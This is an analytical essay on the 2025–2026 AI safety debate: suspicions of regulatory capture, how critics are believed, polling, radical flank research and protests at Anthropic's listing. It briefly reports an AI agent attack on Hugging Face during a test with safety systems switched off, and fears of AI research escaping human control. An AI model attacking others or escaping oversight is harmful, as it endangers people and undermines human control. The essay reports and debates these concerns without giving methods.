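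Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative commentator Erickson argues that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before free models catch up. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues more carefully that audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff, which the largest companies can afford but small developers can't. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety systems in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, yet none of the proposed laws dealt with how companies contain such tests.

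Scott Alexander answered these suspicions in October on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cited a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which over half of the AI researchers asked saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so "over half" is the top of the range, but even the low end is a large share of the researchers.

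Alexander also showed that the companies' leaders were worried about AI long before they ran AI companies. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the need for AI organisations to cooperate so that safety did not suffer. Musk was calling AI the biggest existential threat in 2014. Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies, Anthropic especially, discourage current staff from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if they were using the subject as advertising.

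This is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger to sell products, but much weaker evidence that their proposals are fair to competitors. Alexander quotes Altman as writing in 2015, before he founded OpenAI, that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone who believes this, and believes he is one of the good guys, will sincerely ask for rules that help his own company.

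The leaked draft doesn't fit the capture theory very well. The FRONTIER Act would reserve full licensing for very large companies, so it would burden Anthropic but not its small rivals. A company that preferred a weaker bill was probably trying to protect itself from regulation, not to keep out newcomers. Anthropic's position on free models fits the theory better. According to Willison, it did not sign a July open letter supporting them, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on free models.

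Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, accepted the warning but distrusted the people giving it. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, urged Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies. Lawmakers could follow this advice without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

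### Did critics persuade the companies, or push them?

People who want companies to improve from within could treat the July statement as a success. Zvi called it the most important open letter in years, and Kokotajlo became much more optimistic that the world would choose a sensible course.

Soares was glad that the employees had admitted that automated research might run beyond human control, but he thought their opening line, that a better future was "not guaranteed", was absurdly mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it. He wanted the signatories to say that society might need the option to stop. Zvi agreed with Soares's wording but thought many fewer people would have signed a statement that included the word "stop". He was probably right, since some signatories openly opposed stopping.

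ControlAI had called the June essay "deliberately vague" and concluded that companies would not lead a slowdown. Amadori, also of ControlAI, complained that Amodei's June proposal restricted the release of models when the danger came from developing them. In the November essay, Amodei addresses part of this complaint by calling for risk assessments before training and limits on what companies do with unreleased models. But he also moved away from a pause. In June his company had expected to join one if others verifiably did, and in November he called pausing undesirable. Zvi has asked him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which he had not done in the essay.

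Outside pressure can't fully explain the companies' change of language, because Favaro and Clark wrote before the Hugging Face attack, but it better explains the timing of the companies' statements in September. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter on 4 September in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to pace development together. Coxon resigned four days later. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same day and dropped its opposition to four Californian bills. Amodei published his essay on 11 September, by AI Central's account. He cited faster progress and the attack as his reasons and did not credit campaigners, but executives seldom credit their opponents.

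Each explanation implies something about how the companies should behave, and some of it can already be checked.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | The evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders are worried | Companies accept delays that no incident or law forces on them | Anthropic delayed pretraining, but chose a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends |
| Outside pressure moved them | Their promises grow with public alarm and shrink when it fades | Promises grew from July to September, and the alarm has not yet faded |
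| Pacing is a substitute for a pause | Leaders avoid backing even a pause that everyone joins | Anthropic conditionally accepted one in June, but Amodei rejected pausing in November |
| The warnings are marketing | They stop once the shares are sold | Amodei published his second essay 11 days after the listing |
| The companies want regulatory capture | They seek rules that hurt small rivals more than themselves | Mixed, since the crackdown on distillation fits and the proposed licensing does not |

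The marketing explanation is harder to test than the table suggests, because a listed company still cares about its share price. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning the November essay came out, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

What Anthropic does in January will be a better test. If Amodei extends the delay while OpenAI and Google keep training, Anthropic will give up part of a lead that he says is rarely more than a few months, which would be hard to explain as marketing. If the company starts on schedule and keeps the wait at 14 days, ControlAI's doubts will look justified.

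## Which critics are believed, and by whom

Abolitionists and reformists have different explanations of how critics come to be believed, and each explanation fits some audiences better than others. Voters may trust a protester who tells them plainly that AI could kill them, while an engineer who trains the models may stop reading at the first technical mistake. A congressional aide may only want to know which clause to change. So even if events prove ControlAI right about Anthropic, not everyone will believe its next warning.

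### The argument from candour

Abolitionists argue that people judge a danger partly by what worried experts ask for. If a doctor suspects a heart attack but only asks the patient to keep a more detailed diary, the patient will reasonably conclude that nothing much is wrong. Likewise, a critic who thinks AI may kill everyone but asks only for better safety reports gives lawmakers the wrong idea of what the critic believes.

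In 2023 Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour turned this argument into a charge of cowardice. They wrote that too many people in the safety community privately wanted to stop progress towards human-level AI but thought this infeasible, so they argued for smaller measures and kept quiet about the rest to avoid looking extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably left others believing something false, and they accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". They said this behaviour also hurt their own campaign, since people kept telling them that most of the safety community disagreed with them.

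One reader objected that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. Another asked whether most of the accused believed that AI development should stop. If they didn't, their accusers would be treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty.

The minimum-wage reply is right, but only if the campaigner for $15 does not hide the preference for $20, as the reader also said. Karnofsky met that condition in 2023, when he wrote that he would want a global pause if everyone shared his views. Christiano published his thoughts on scaling policies in the same month as the accusation, and by September 2026 he was much blunter. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very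 near term.

### Bensinger and Alexander

The argument resumed in spring 2026 between Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, and Scott Alexander. Bensinger had posted on X that effective altruists tended to present their views strategically when they should have reported them plainly. He thought ordinary scientists in their place would have been more likely to blurt out their fears, and that society depends on experts doing so.

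Alexander replied that he had not seen much of this. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for five to ten more years. Alexander wrote that if neither called the situation hopeless, it was because they didn't think it was. He also thought MIRI's manner put people off. Readers often told him that his own writing had made them take the risk seriously after MIRI's had driven them away.

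In a longer answer, Bensinger proposed judging Anthropic by what its average statement conveyed, giving more weight to the statements it worked hardest to publicise, rather than by whether a determined reader could find an alarming quotation from Amodei. Amodei had given his 25% estimate on stage when someone asked, and few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant. Bensinger also quoted him telling lawmakers that "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks makes them hard to approach". Bensinger argued that someone who expected extremely powerful AI within years should not call its risks distant.

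Bensinger's test is good, although nobody has carried it out. His best evidence is the remark to lawmakers, since a senator who heard it would have learned almost nothing about Amodei's real fears. But the test works much better against a company with a publicity department than against Karnofsky, who had put his views on his own blog. Anthropic would also do better on it after September 2026, when Amodei made his warnings about as prominent as he could.

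### The argument from precision

Reformists argue that listeners can check a narrow claim. When PauseAI accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, anyone could compare the release date with the date of the report. Nobody can look up whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so people judge that claim partly by whether the speaker has been right about smaller things.

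The exchange on X shows how quickly a critic can lose this kind of trust. Shlegeris, who knew many of the people at Open Philanthropy, wrote that Bensinger had badly misdescribed their views, and advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's accounts of what other people believed. Bensinger apologised and called his original post sloppy. In a later conversation, which he published, he also accepted that he had misread a review of MIRI's book: he had taken the reviewer to think the present course was basically fine, although the reviewer had called the risk of an AI takeover enormously important.

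Shlegeris also corrected Alexander, who had accused MIRI and some campaigners of sabotaging everyone else's strategies. Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI was doing so on purpose. The exchange probably made both men more credible to the few hundred people following it.

But a critic can get every date and threshold right and still give readers a false picture of the danger by never mentioning the fear behind the complaint. Critics can be precise and also open about their larger concern, as PauseAI was when it asked Google for small disclosures while openly stating that it wanted a moratorium.

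### The public

Both kinds of critic can cite polls in their favor, because the answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI regulation, made voters choose between pairs of policies. The institute reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 63% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe, while 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

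In September the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters about a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported it. The firm published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning probably had little effect on them. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the poll asked about both in one question, so we can't tell how many people would support either alone.

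But a week later, a CBS News and YouGov poll found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the US had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Some of the voters who backed the bill may have understood a temporary pause as a way of slowing down. Two polls from October asked about the pace and dangers of AI without proposing a policy. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran one (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and Ipsos ran the other for ABC News and the Washington Post (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

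| Pollster and date (2026) | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a temporary ban on stronger AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | The temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | Whether companies should wait to build AI smarter than people until they can show control of it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
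| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News and YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow or stop AI | Slow it, with very few for stopping completely |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
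| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | US adults | The risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% call it high |

In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. About twice as many people therefore already share a critic's concern if it is hacking or jobs than if it is extinction. That favours reformists, who can choose which concern to raise with each audience. But the 82% who would make companies wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI support something close to FLI's proposed prohibition, perhaps without thinking of it as a prohibition.

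The unease also predates the protests and resignations of 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, also for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Campaigners can't take much credit for opinions people already held, although they may have made those opinions matter more to politicians.

The polls disagree about which age group is most worried. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, and the Ipsos poll also found young people more pessimistic. The institute recruited its voters from people who had signed up for online surveys, which may explain part of the difference. A campaign that relied on any one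 of these polls to decide which age group to target could easily choose the wrong one.

None of these pollsters asked which critics people believed. The closest thing to a test of an abolitionist's message is a survey of people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

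People who had heard less of the argument changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who knew a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that a blunt warning persuades newcomers but not specialists, though ten experts is a very small sample. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Most importantly, nobody heard a reformist's talk for comparison. An experiment that randomly assigned people to hear the same speaker call for either a halt or stricter standards would give much better evidence about which message people believe. Studies of the radical flank effect address a different question, how a movement's radicals change support for its moderates.

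### Legislators

There is much less evidence about lawmakers, and nobody seems to have surveyed members of Congress or their staff about which critics they trust. What they sign is weak, indirect evidence of whom they believe, because a politician may support a bill to please voters or a donor.

Lawmakers have responded to both kinds of criticism. Sixty British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's modest letter about Google, while Sanders and Casar took up a demand much closer to that of the abolitionists. More politicians supported the letter, but signing one is a much smaller commitment than sponsoring a bill.

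The case for candour is strongest with lawmakers, who often hear about the danger from people with a reason to understate it. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then steered the question towards jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that this was not Altman's worst fear, and when they pressed Altman, he said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". A senator who relied on that answer would have had little reason to consider a halt. Reformists can reply that noticing the evasion took detailed knowledge of Altman's record.

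### AI researchers

In October 2023 Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%.

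The group repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers, and the results came out in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or lasting severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median had therefore about doubled since the previous survey, while the mean had changed little. Astral Codex Ten reports that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

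The 10% median is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, so most researchers evidently don't accept MIRI's argument in full. It is also far above the risk at which most people would accept a technology. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Reformists and abolitionists disagree over whether to slow or stop, so the combined figure can't show which option researchers prefer.

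Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, worried in 2023 that campaigns for a pause would lose this audience. He sketched two futures. In one, the safety community knows more about cutting-edge models than anyone else, so the best young researchers keep coming to discuss them, and governments can hire competent people when the public demands regulation. In the other, the community resembles the environmental movement, with more reach but few friends among the people who understand the technology. Researchers are told they are "worse than Hitler", which he said had happened to a friend. Activists oppose useful alignment work for fear of helping the companies, and the resulting laws are full of loopholes.

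Ngo admitted he was caricaturing both futures. He also thought public advocacy could be valuable and asked campaigners to consider its effect on the community's culture. One reader suggested the outcomes could be reversed, with the friendly technical community making too little progress and drawing more talent into building AI, while a movement like environmentalism won laws and moved hundreds of billions of dollars into safer technology.

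Both pictures rest on anecdotes, but later events fit the reader's better than Ngo's. After three years of protests, more than 1,300 company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, so pause campaigners evidently did not make skilled researchers unwilling to engage with the subject. But nobody knows how many more would have signed if the subject had never become associated with protest.

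For *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety specialists what mistakes the movement had made. Four thought that some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and their examples included Yudkowsky's confidence and PauseAI's protests. Three thought that calling for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. But David Krueger thought the movement was too timid to say that AI might take over, and three people thought it was too close to the leading companies.

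These numbers count only the people who raised a point unprompted, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, although many participants criticised it. The interviews ended in February 2024, well before AI agents had attacked anyone, and some participants have since become much more outspoken.

### Company staff

Hubinger said in an interview that Conjecture was handling its outreach badly because it attacked sensible proposals such as scaling policies. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger answered him publicly: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees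 were generally more concerned.

Coxon's decision to speak out was close to what Leahy and Gabe had asked insiders to do three years earlier. They predicted that others would speak honestly once respected people did, and several researchers did speak up within days of Coxon. But he had trained models at both companies, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as ignorant. He also accused executives of softening their language in the press. Bensinger makes the same complaint, but Coxon had heard what the executives said in private.

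The staff who replied shared the fear, but their replies don't show that they had adopted the abolitionists' remedy. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and wrote that the company was trying its best. Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found a similar gap. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, yet they disagreed about how to govern it. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Anthropic staff may therefore be more likely than academics to believe a warning about self-improvement.

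### What makes people stop listening

Failed forecasts hurt the credibility of anyone who makes confident ones. In the late 1990s, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He long ago disowned much of what he wrote then, but critics still bring up the guess. Nine of FAR AI's 17 interviewees thought the movement had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Some pointed out that today's models learned from vast amounts of text, whereas the early theorists had imagined an agent reasoning its way to intelligence from first principles. Hubinger defended the early work because MIRI had no capable models to experiment on at the time.

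Some of the reformists' forecasts have also failed, including their hope that tests would give clear warnings. They have been ridiculed less for this, perhaps because a wrong prediction about a company's policy makes a less interesting story than one about the end of the world.

Reformists lose more trust because of their ties to the industry. When Ngo posted his warning about pause campaigns, a reader asked him to state prominently that he worked at OpenAI, and he added a note within the hour. The reader recalled liking advertising much more while working at Google and becoming cynical about it again after leaving. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab paid her, in one of the video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. Industry ties can weaken even a frightening statement.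 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by what Anthropic's staff were saying but suspected that some of it was publicity before the company's listing.

Abolitionists are more easily discredited by what others on their side say or do. Opponents can make a peaceful campaigner look dangerous by citing the murder threats that Stop AI's co-founder allegedly made, even though the group expelled him. They can use Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes in the same way, although it concerned governments, not protesters. Company staff have the most reason to listen, since they are the people an attack would hurt.

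PauseAI's disavowal of violence is more convincing than Stop AI's, because Holly Elmore had thrown out Stop AI's founders before anyone accused them of it. She gave up committed volunteers when nobody was pressing her to. But a voter or an engineer would have to know that history to tell the two groups apart, and no pollster has asked whether they can.

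## Allies, and the effect of radical critics on moderate ones

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the change that a movement's radical wing makes to support for its moderate wing. The effect is positive when moderates look reasonable beside the radicals and negative when people judge the whole movement by its most extreme members. Stop AI's blockades might lead a voter to think better of PauseAI for staying within the law, but a voter who can't tell the two groups apart might hold the blockades against both.

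Radical groups have both harmed and helped moderate ones. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) cites a study of British animal rights campaigns in which the media treated moderates as no better than radicals, which made them all much less effective. The paper also notes that many people once saw the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation that works through courts and legislation, as radical. The NAACP came to look moderate after groups such as the Black Panther Party began armed patrols.

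### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while asking whether black radicals had harmed the civil rights movement, as many people assumed. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) explains that he tested this by examining the money civil rights groups received from outside sources such as churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. His data covered seven major organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022).

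Moderate civil rights groups such as the National Urban League took in much more outside money in the 1960s, while other groups became more militant and lost many of their white donors. If the radicals had discredited the cause, donors should have given the moderate groups less. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the cause on balance.

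The timing fits his conclusion, but moderates also won the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act in those years, and donors like to back success. Records like these also can't easily show whether the radical tactics or the moderates' gains came first, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting more support.

Haines's result probably transfers poorly to AI. Much of the money for AI safety has come from a few donors inside the community, who know people in both wings. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars while also funding reformist work, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Donors like these already know that METR is moderate, without a blockade for contrast. A foundation that had never funded AI safety might react more as foundations did in the 1960s.

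### Radical tactics and radical aims

Experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide who hears about the radicals. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) recruited 1,116 people online for an experiment on animal rights and 1,656 for one on climate change. Each participant read about one campaign group, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

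The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the second, moderate group.

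| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Reading about another group's radical tactics raised participants' support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. It also made them see the moderate group as less extreme and identify with it more, whichever political party they preferred. The other group's aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group.

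These gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. If support followed a bell curve, a typical participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than about 56% of those who had not. The first group also lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut its support from 3.94 to 2.99, and radical aims cut it from 4.46 to 2.53.

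Most abolitionists have radical aims but lawful tactics. MIRI publishes books and draft treaties, and PauseAI organises marches. Based on these results, both would lose support because of their aims, and neither would noticeably affect the popularity of reformists. Stop AI has both radical aims and radical tactics. In both experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates less when the group using them also had radical aims, although that difference could be due to chance.

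The experiments also made it easy to tell the groups apart. Participants read about one right after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say may have sharpened the contrast, and nobody tried to persuade them that the two were the same. AI companies have a reason to try to persuade people of this about their critics. OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits with quite different demands, asking whether the same rich rivals backed them. The overlapping friendships in the AI safety community would make such a claim easier to believe than it would be about two invented groups.

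### Less favourable results

Willer and Feinberg had earlier run six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. They found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause itself, a problem Stanford Graduate School of Business calls the "activist's dilemma".

Later studies disagree about whether radical protest reduces support for the whole movement or only for the activists involved. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found that extreme protests made people less willing to join the climate movement and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax. Support fell further as protests became more extreme, and moderate groups gained nothing. But Nylund and colleagues, whose work appears in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found no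 loss of support for the wider movement. In their tests of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, blockades and spray paint turned people only against the activists who used them.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two similar experiments with different results. Participants read invented newspaper articles about a protest. Among 485 people who read about a British dispute over university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about American opposition to fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

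Almost all these studies found that extreme tactics hurt the people who use them, but they did not consistently find a benefit to moderates. A campaigner who blocked a company's door to help PauseAI would be accepting a likely loss for a small and uncertain gain.

The best-known evidence from a real campaign comes from Britain, where the protest group Just Stop Oil spent several days in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result.

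The researchers linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade, so there was no comparison group. A United Nations climate summit also opened in Egypt at about the same time, and coverage of it could have made people warmer towards Friends of the Earth.

The size of the audience is a bigger problem for AI. The M25 protest held up thousands of drivers and led the national news, and about half the population already supported Friends of the Earth. A few people protesting outside an office in San Francisco reach far fewer voters, many of whom could not name a moderate AI safety group to support instead.

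### When a company settles with the moderates

Radicals may also help moderates without changing public opinion, if companies fear the radicals. In *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, Baron (2012) modelled firms that face a confrontational group and a cooperative one. In his model, a greater threat from the confrontational group makes firms compete harder to work with the cooperative one. Wal-Mart, for example, began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 and gained some protection from harsher critics.

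Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, developed the idea in a model with two internet firms and two privacy groups. Each firm offers the moderate group a privacy policy that would reduce the firm's profit by x. The moderates endorse one firm, and the endorsement is worth r to it. The radicals leave that firm alone and attack the other, which gives in and loses h.

A firm that the moderates pick therefore ends up with r − x, and a firm they reject ends up with −h. Each firm keeps raising its offer until the two outcomes are equally good:

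r − x = −h, so x = r + h

Every extra dollar of harm that the radicals can threaten is worth a dollar to the moderates, even though the moderates make no threats themselves. The moderates, or donors who support both groups, therefore have a reason to fund the radicals' campaign. The table uses the paper's figures, with an endorsement worth $20.

| Moderates' payment to the radicals | Harm the radicals threaten (h) | Predicted offer to the moderates (x) | Gain from the last $10 |
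|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $50 | |
| $10 | $45 | $65 | $15 |
| $20 | $52 | $72 | $7 |

If the moderates care only about their own deal, they should pay only $10, because a second $10 would bring in just $7. If they also count what the radicals win from the other firm, the second $10 brings in $14 and is worth paying.

Baron, Neale and Rao then had people play these roles online and kept 837 usable responses. Offers rose with the threat but stayed $8 to $14 below the predictions, which would make sense if firms were unsure whether the moderates already had a favourite. Of the people playing moderates, 32% paid the radicals nothing, half paid $10 and 17% paid $20. Players earned about a dollar each, and the researchers used the experiment to measure how people behave in the model, not to test whether real companies act this way.

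In AI, the radicals' threat to the companies is still weak. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, while protesters were outside the company. That was about 17% above the company's sale price of $83. If h is close to zero, a company will offer the moderates only about as much as their endorsement is worth.

A law could do far more damage to an AI company than a protest. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion believes there is a 1% chance of a ban that would halve its value. Its expected loss is $7.5 billion, so it would accept quite expensive regulation to remove that risk. This is the strongest version of the argument that abolitionists help reformists, and it may partly explain why OpenAI dropped its opposition to several Californian bills as public alarm grew in September 2026.

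But reformists can't protect a company the way the moderates in the model can. No safety organisation can promise Anthropic that Sanders will drop his bill. Anthropic let METR work inside the company, and within weeks FLI used a figure from METR's report against Anthropic. In *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, Hendrix (2026) reports that Bryce Rogers, an organiser at the New York protest, had also read the report and said it left him with more questions than answers.

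The players in the experiment were also more lenient toward the firm that already had a basic privacy policy. Of those playing the moderates, 69% chose to work with it. Players who could set the radicals' spending separately for each firm spent an average of about $12 against it and about $21 against the other. The AI protests of autumn 2026 concentrated on Anthropic, the company with the best safety grades. Anthropic was listing its shares at the time, and protesters may have thought its staff more likely to listen. But if being careful attracts protesters, companies have less reason to be careful.

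Having moderates fund the radicals looks impractical for AI, too. After OpenAI's subpoenas and the alleged threats by Stop AI's co-founder, a reformist funder found to be paying for blockades could lose its access to companies and lawmakers.

### Why the regulator matters

Grandy and Hiatt studied opposition to hydroelectric power stations in the US from 1987 to 2019. Environmentalists and fishing groups wanted to stop companies from getting licences, and used radical tactics such as protests alongside moderate ones such as formal objections. The combination hurt the companies where regulators had wide discretion over how to apply the law, but left them better off where regulators had little.

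Grandy and Hiatt's explanation is that regulators with wide discretion have to answer to the public for their choices. Radicals damage the regulators' reputation but make poor negotiating partners, so the regulators can respond by acting on the moderates' formal complaints.

California's law leaves regulators little to decide because companies write their own frameworks. The official in charge of licensing under the FRONTIER Act would have far more discretion. If the comparison holds, protests would help reformists more after such a law passed than they do now. But a national fight over AI would be much more partisan than a dispute about one dam, and a president who calls fear of AI a hoax could tell the official to ignore the protesters.

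### The signatories of October 2025

FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence brought together people who agree on little else. The early signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck.

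The statement was short enough that people could sign it without agreeing on why they wanted a prohibition. A religious conservative could sign because building a superior mind seemed like blasphemy, and a retired admiral could sign because rivals might race to build one.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* calls such people "surprising validators", who help opposed groups understand each other. They can make a demand look less partisan and give politicians of either party a familiar name to point to. But a coalition this broad may agree on a prohibition and then split over who should enforce it. Bannon, for example, has spent years attacking international institutions, and MIRI's draft agreement would create one with inspectors.

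### Two protests on one day

The protests on the day Anthropic went public show a different problem. The two crowds made similar demands but nearly opposite predictions.

The San Francisco rally was about losing control of AI. Coxon and Kokotajlo joined Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI risk. Protesters chanted "What's our goal? Human control", according to Africanews, and carried signs that said RSI stood for "Really stupid idea". Habryka feared that pressure from shareholders would push Anthropic to go faster.

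Their demands varied. In *Photos*, Malen (2026) reports hearing calls to ban AI and Anthropic as well as RSI. Ban RSI's own demand would have left Anthropic in business, but the Stop AI members who blocked the entrance later that day wanted far more.

Demonstrators gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York while Dario Amodei and his executives rang the opening bell. Hendrix lists nine groups, including Climate Defiance, the local branches of the Sunrise Movement and the Democratic Socialists of America, the AIDS campaigners ACT UP, and Jewish Voice for Peace. Some demonstrators carried "Freeze AI" signs. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change said that Anthropic was a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He thought AI was a worse bubble than the housing market before 2008, and that ordinary people's pensions would pay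 for it.

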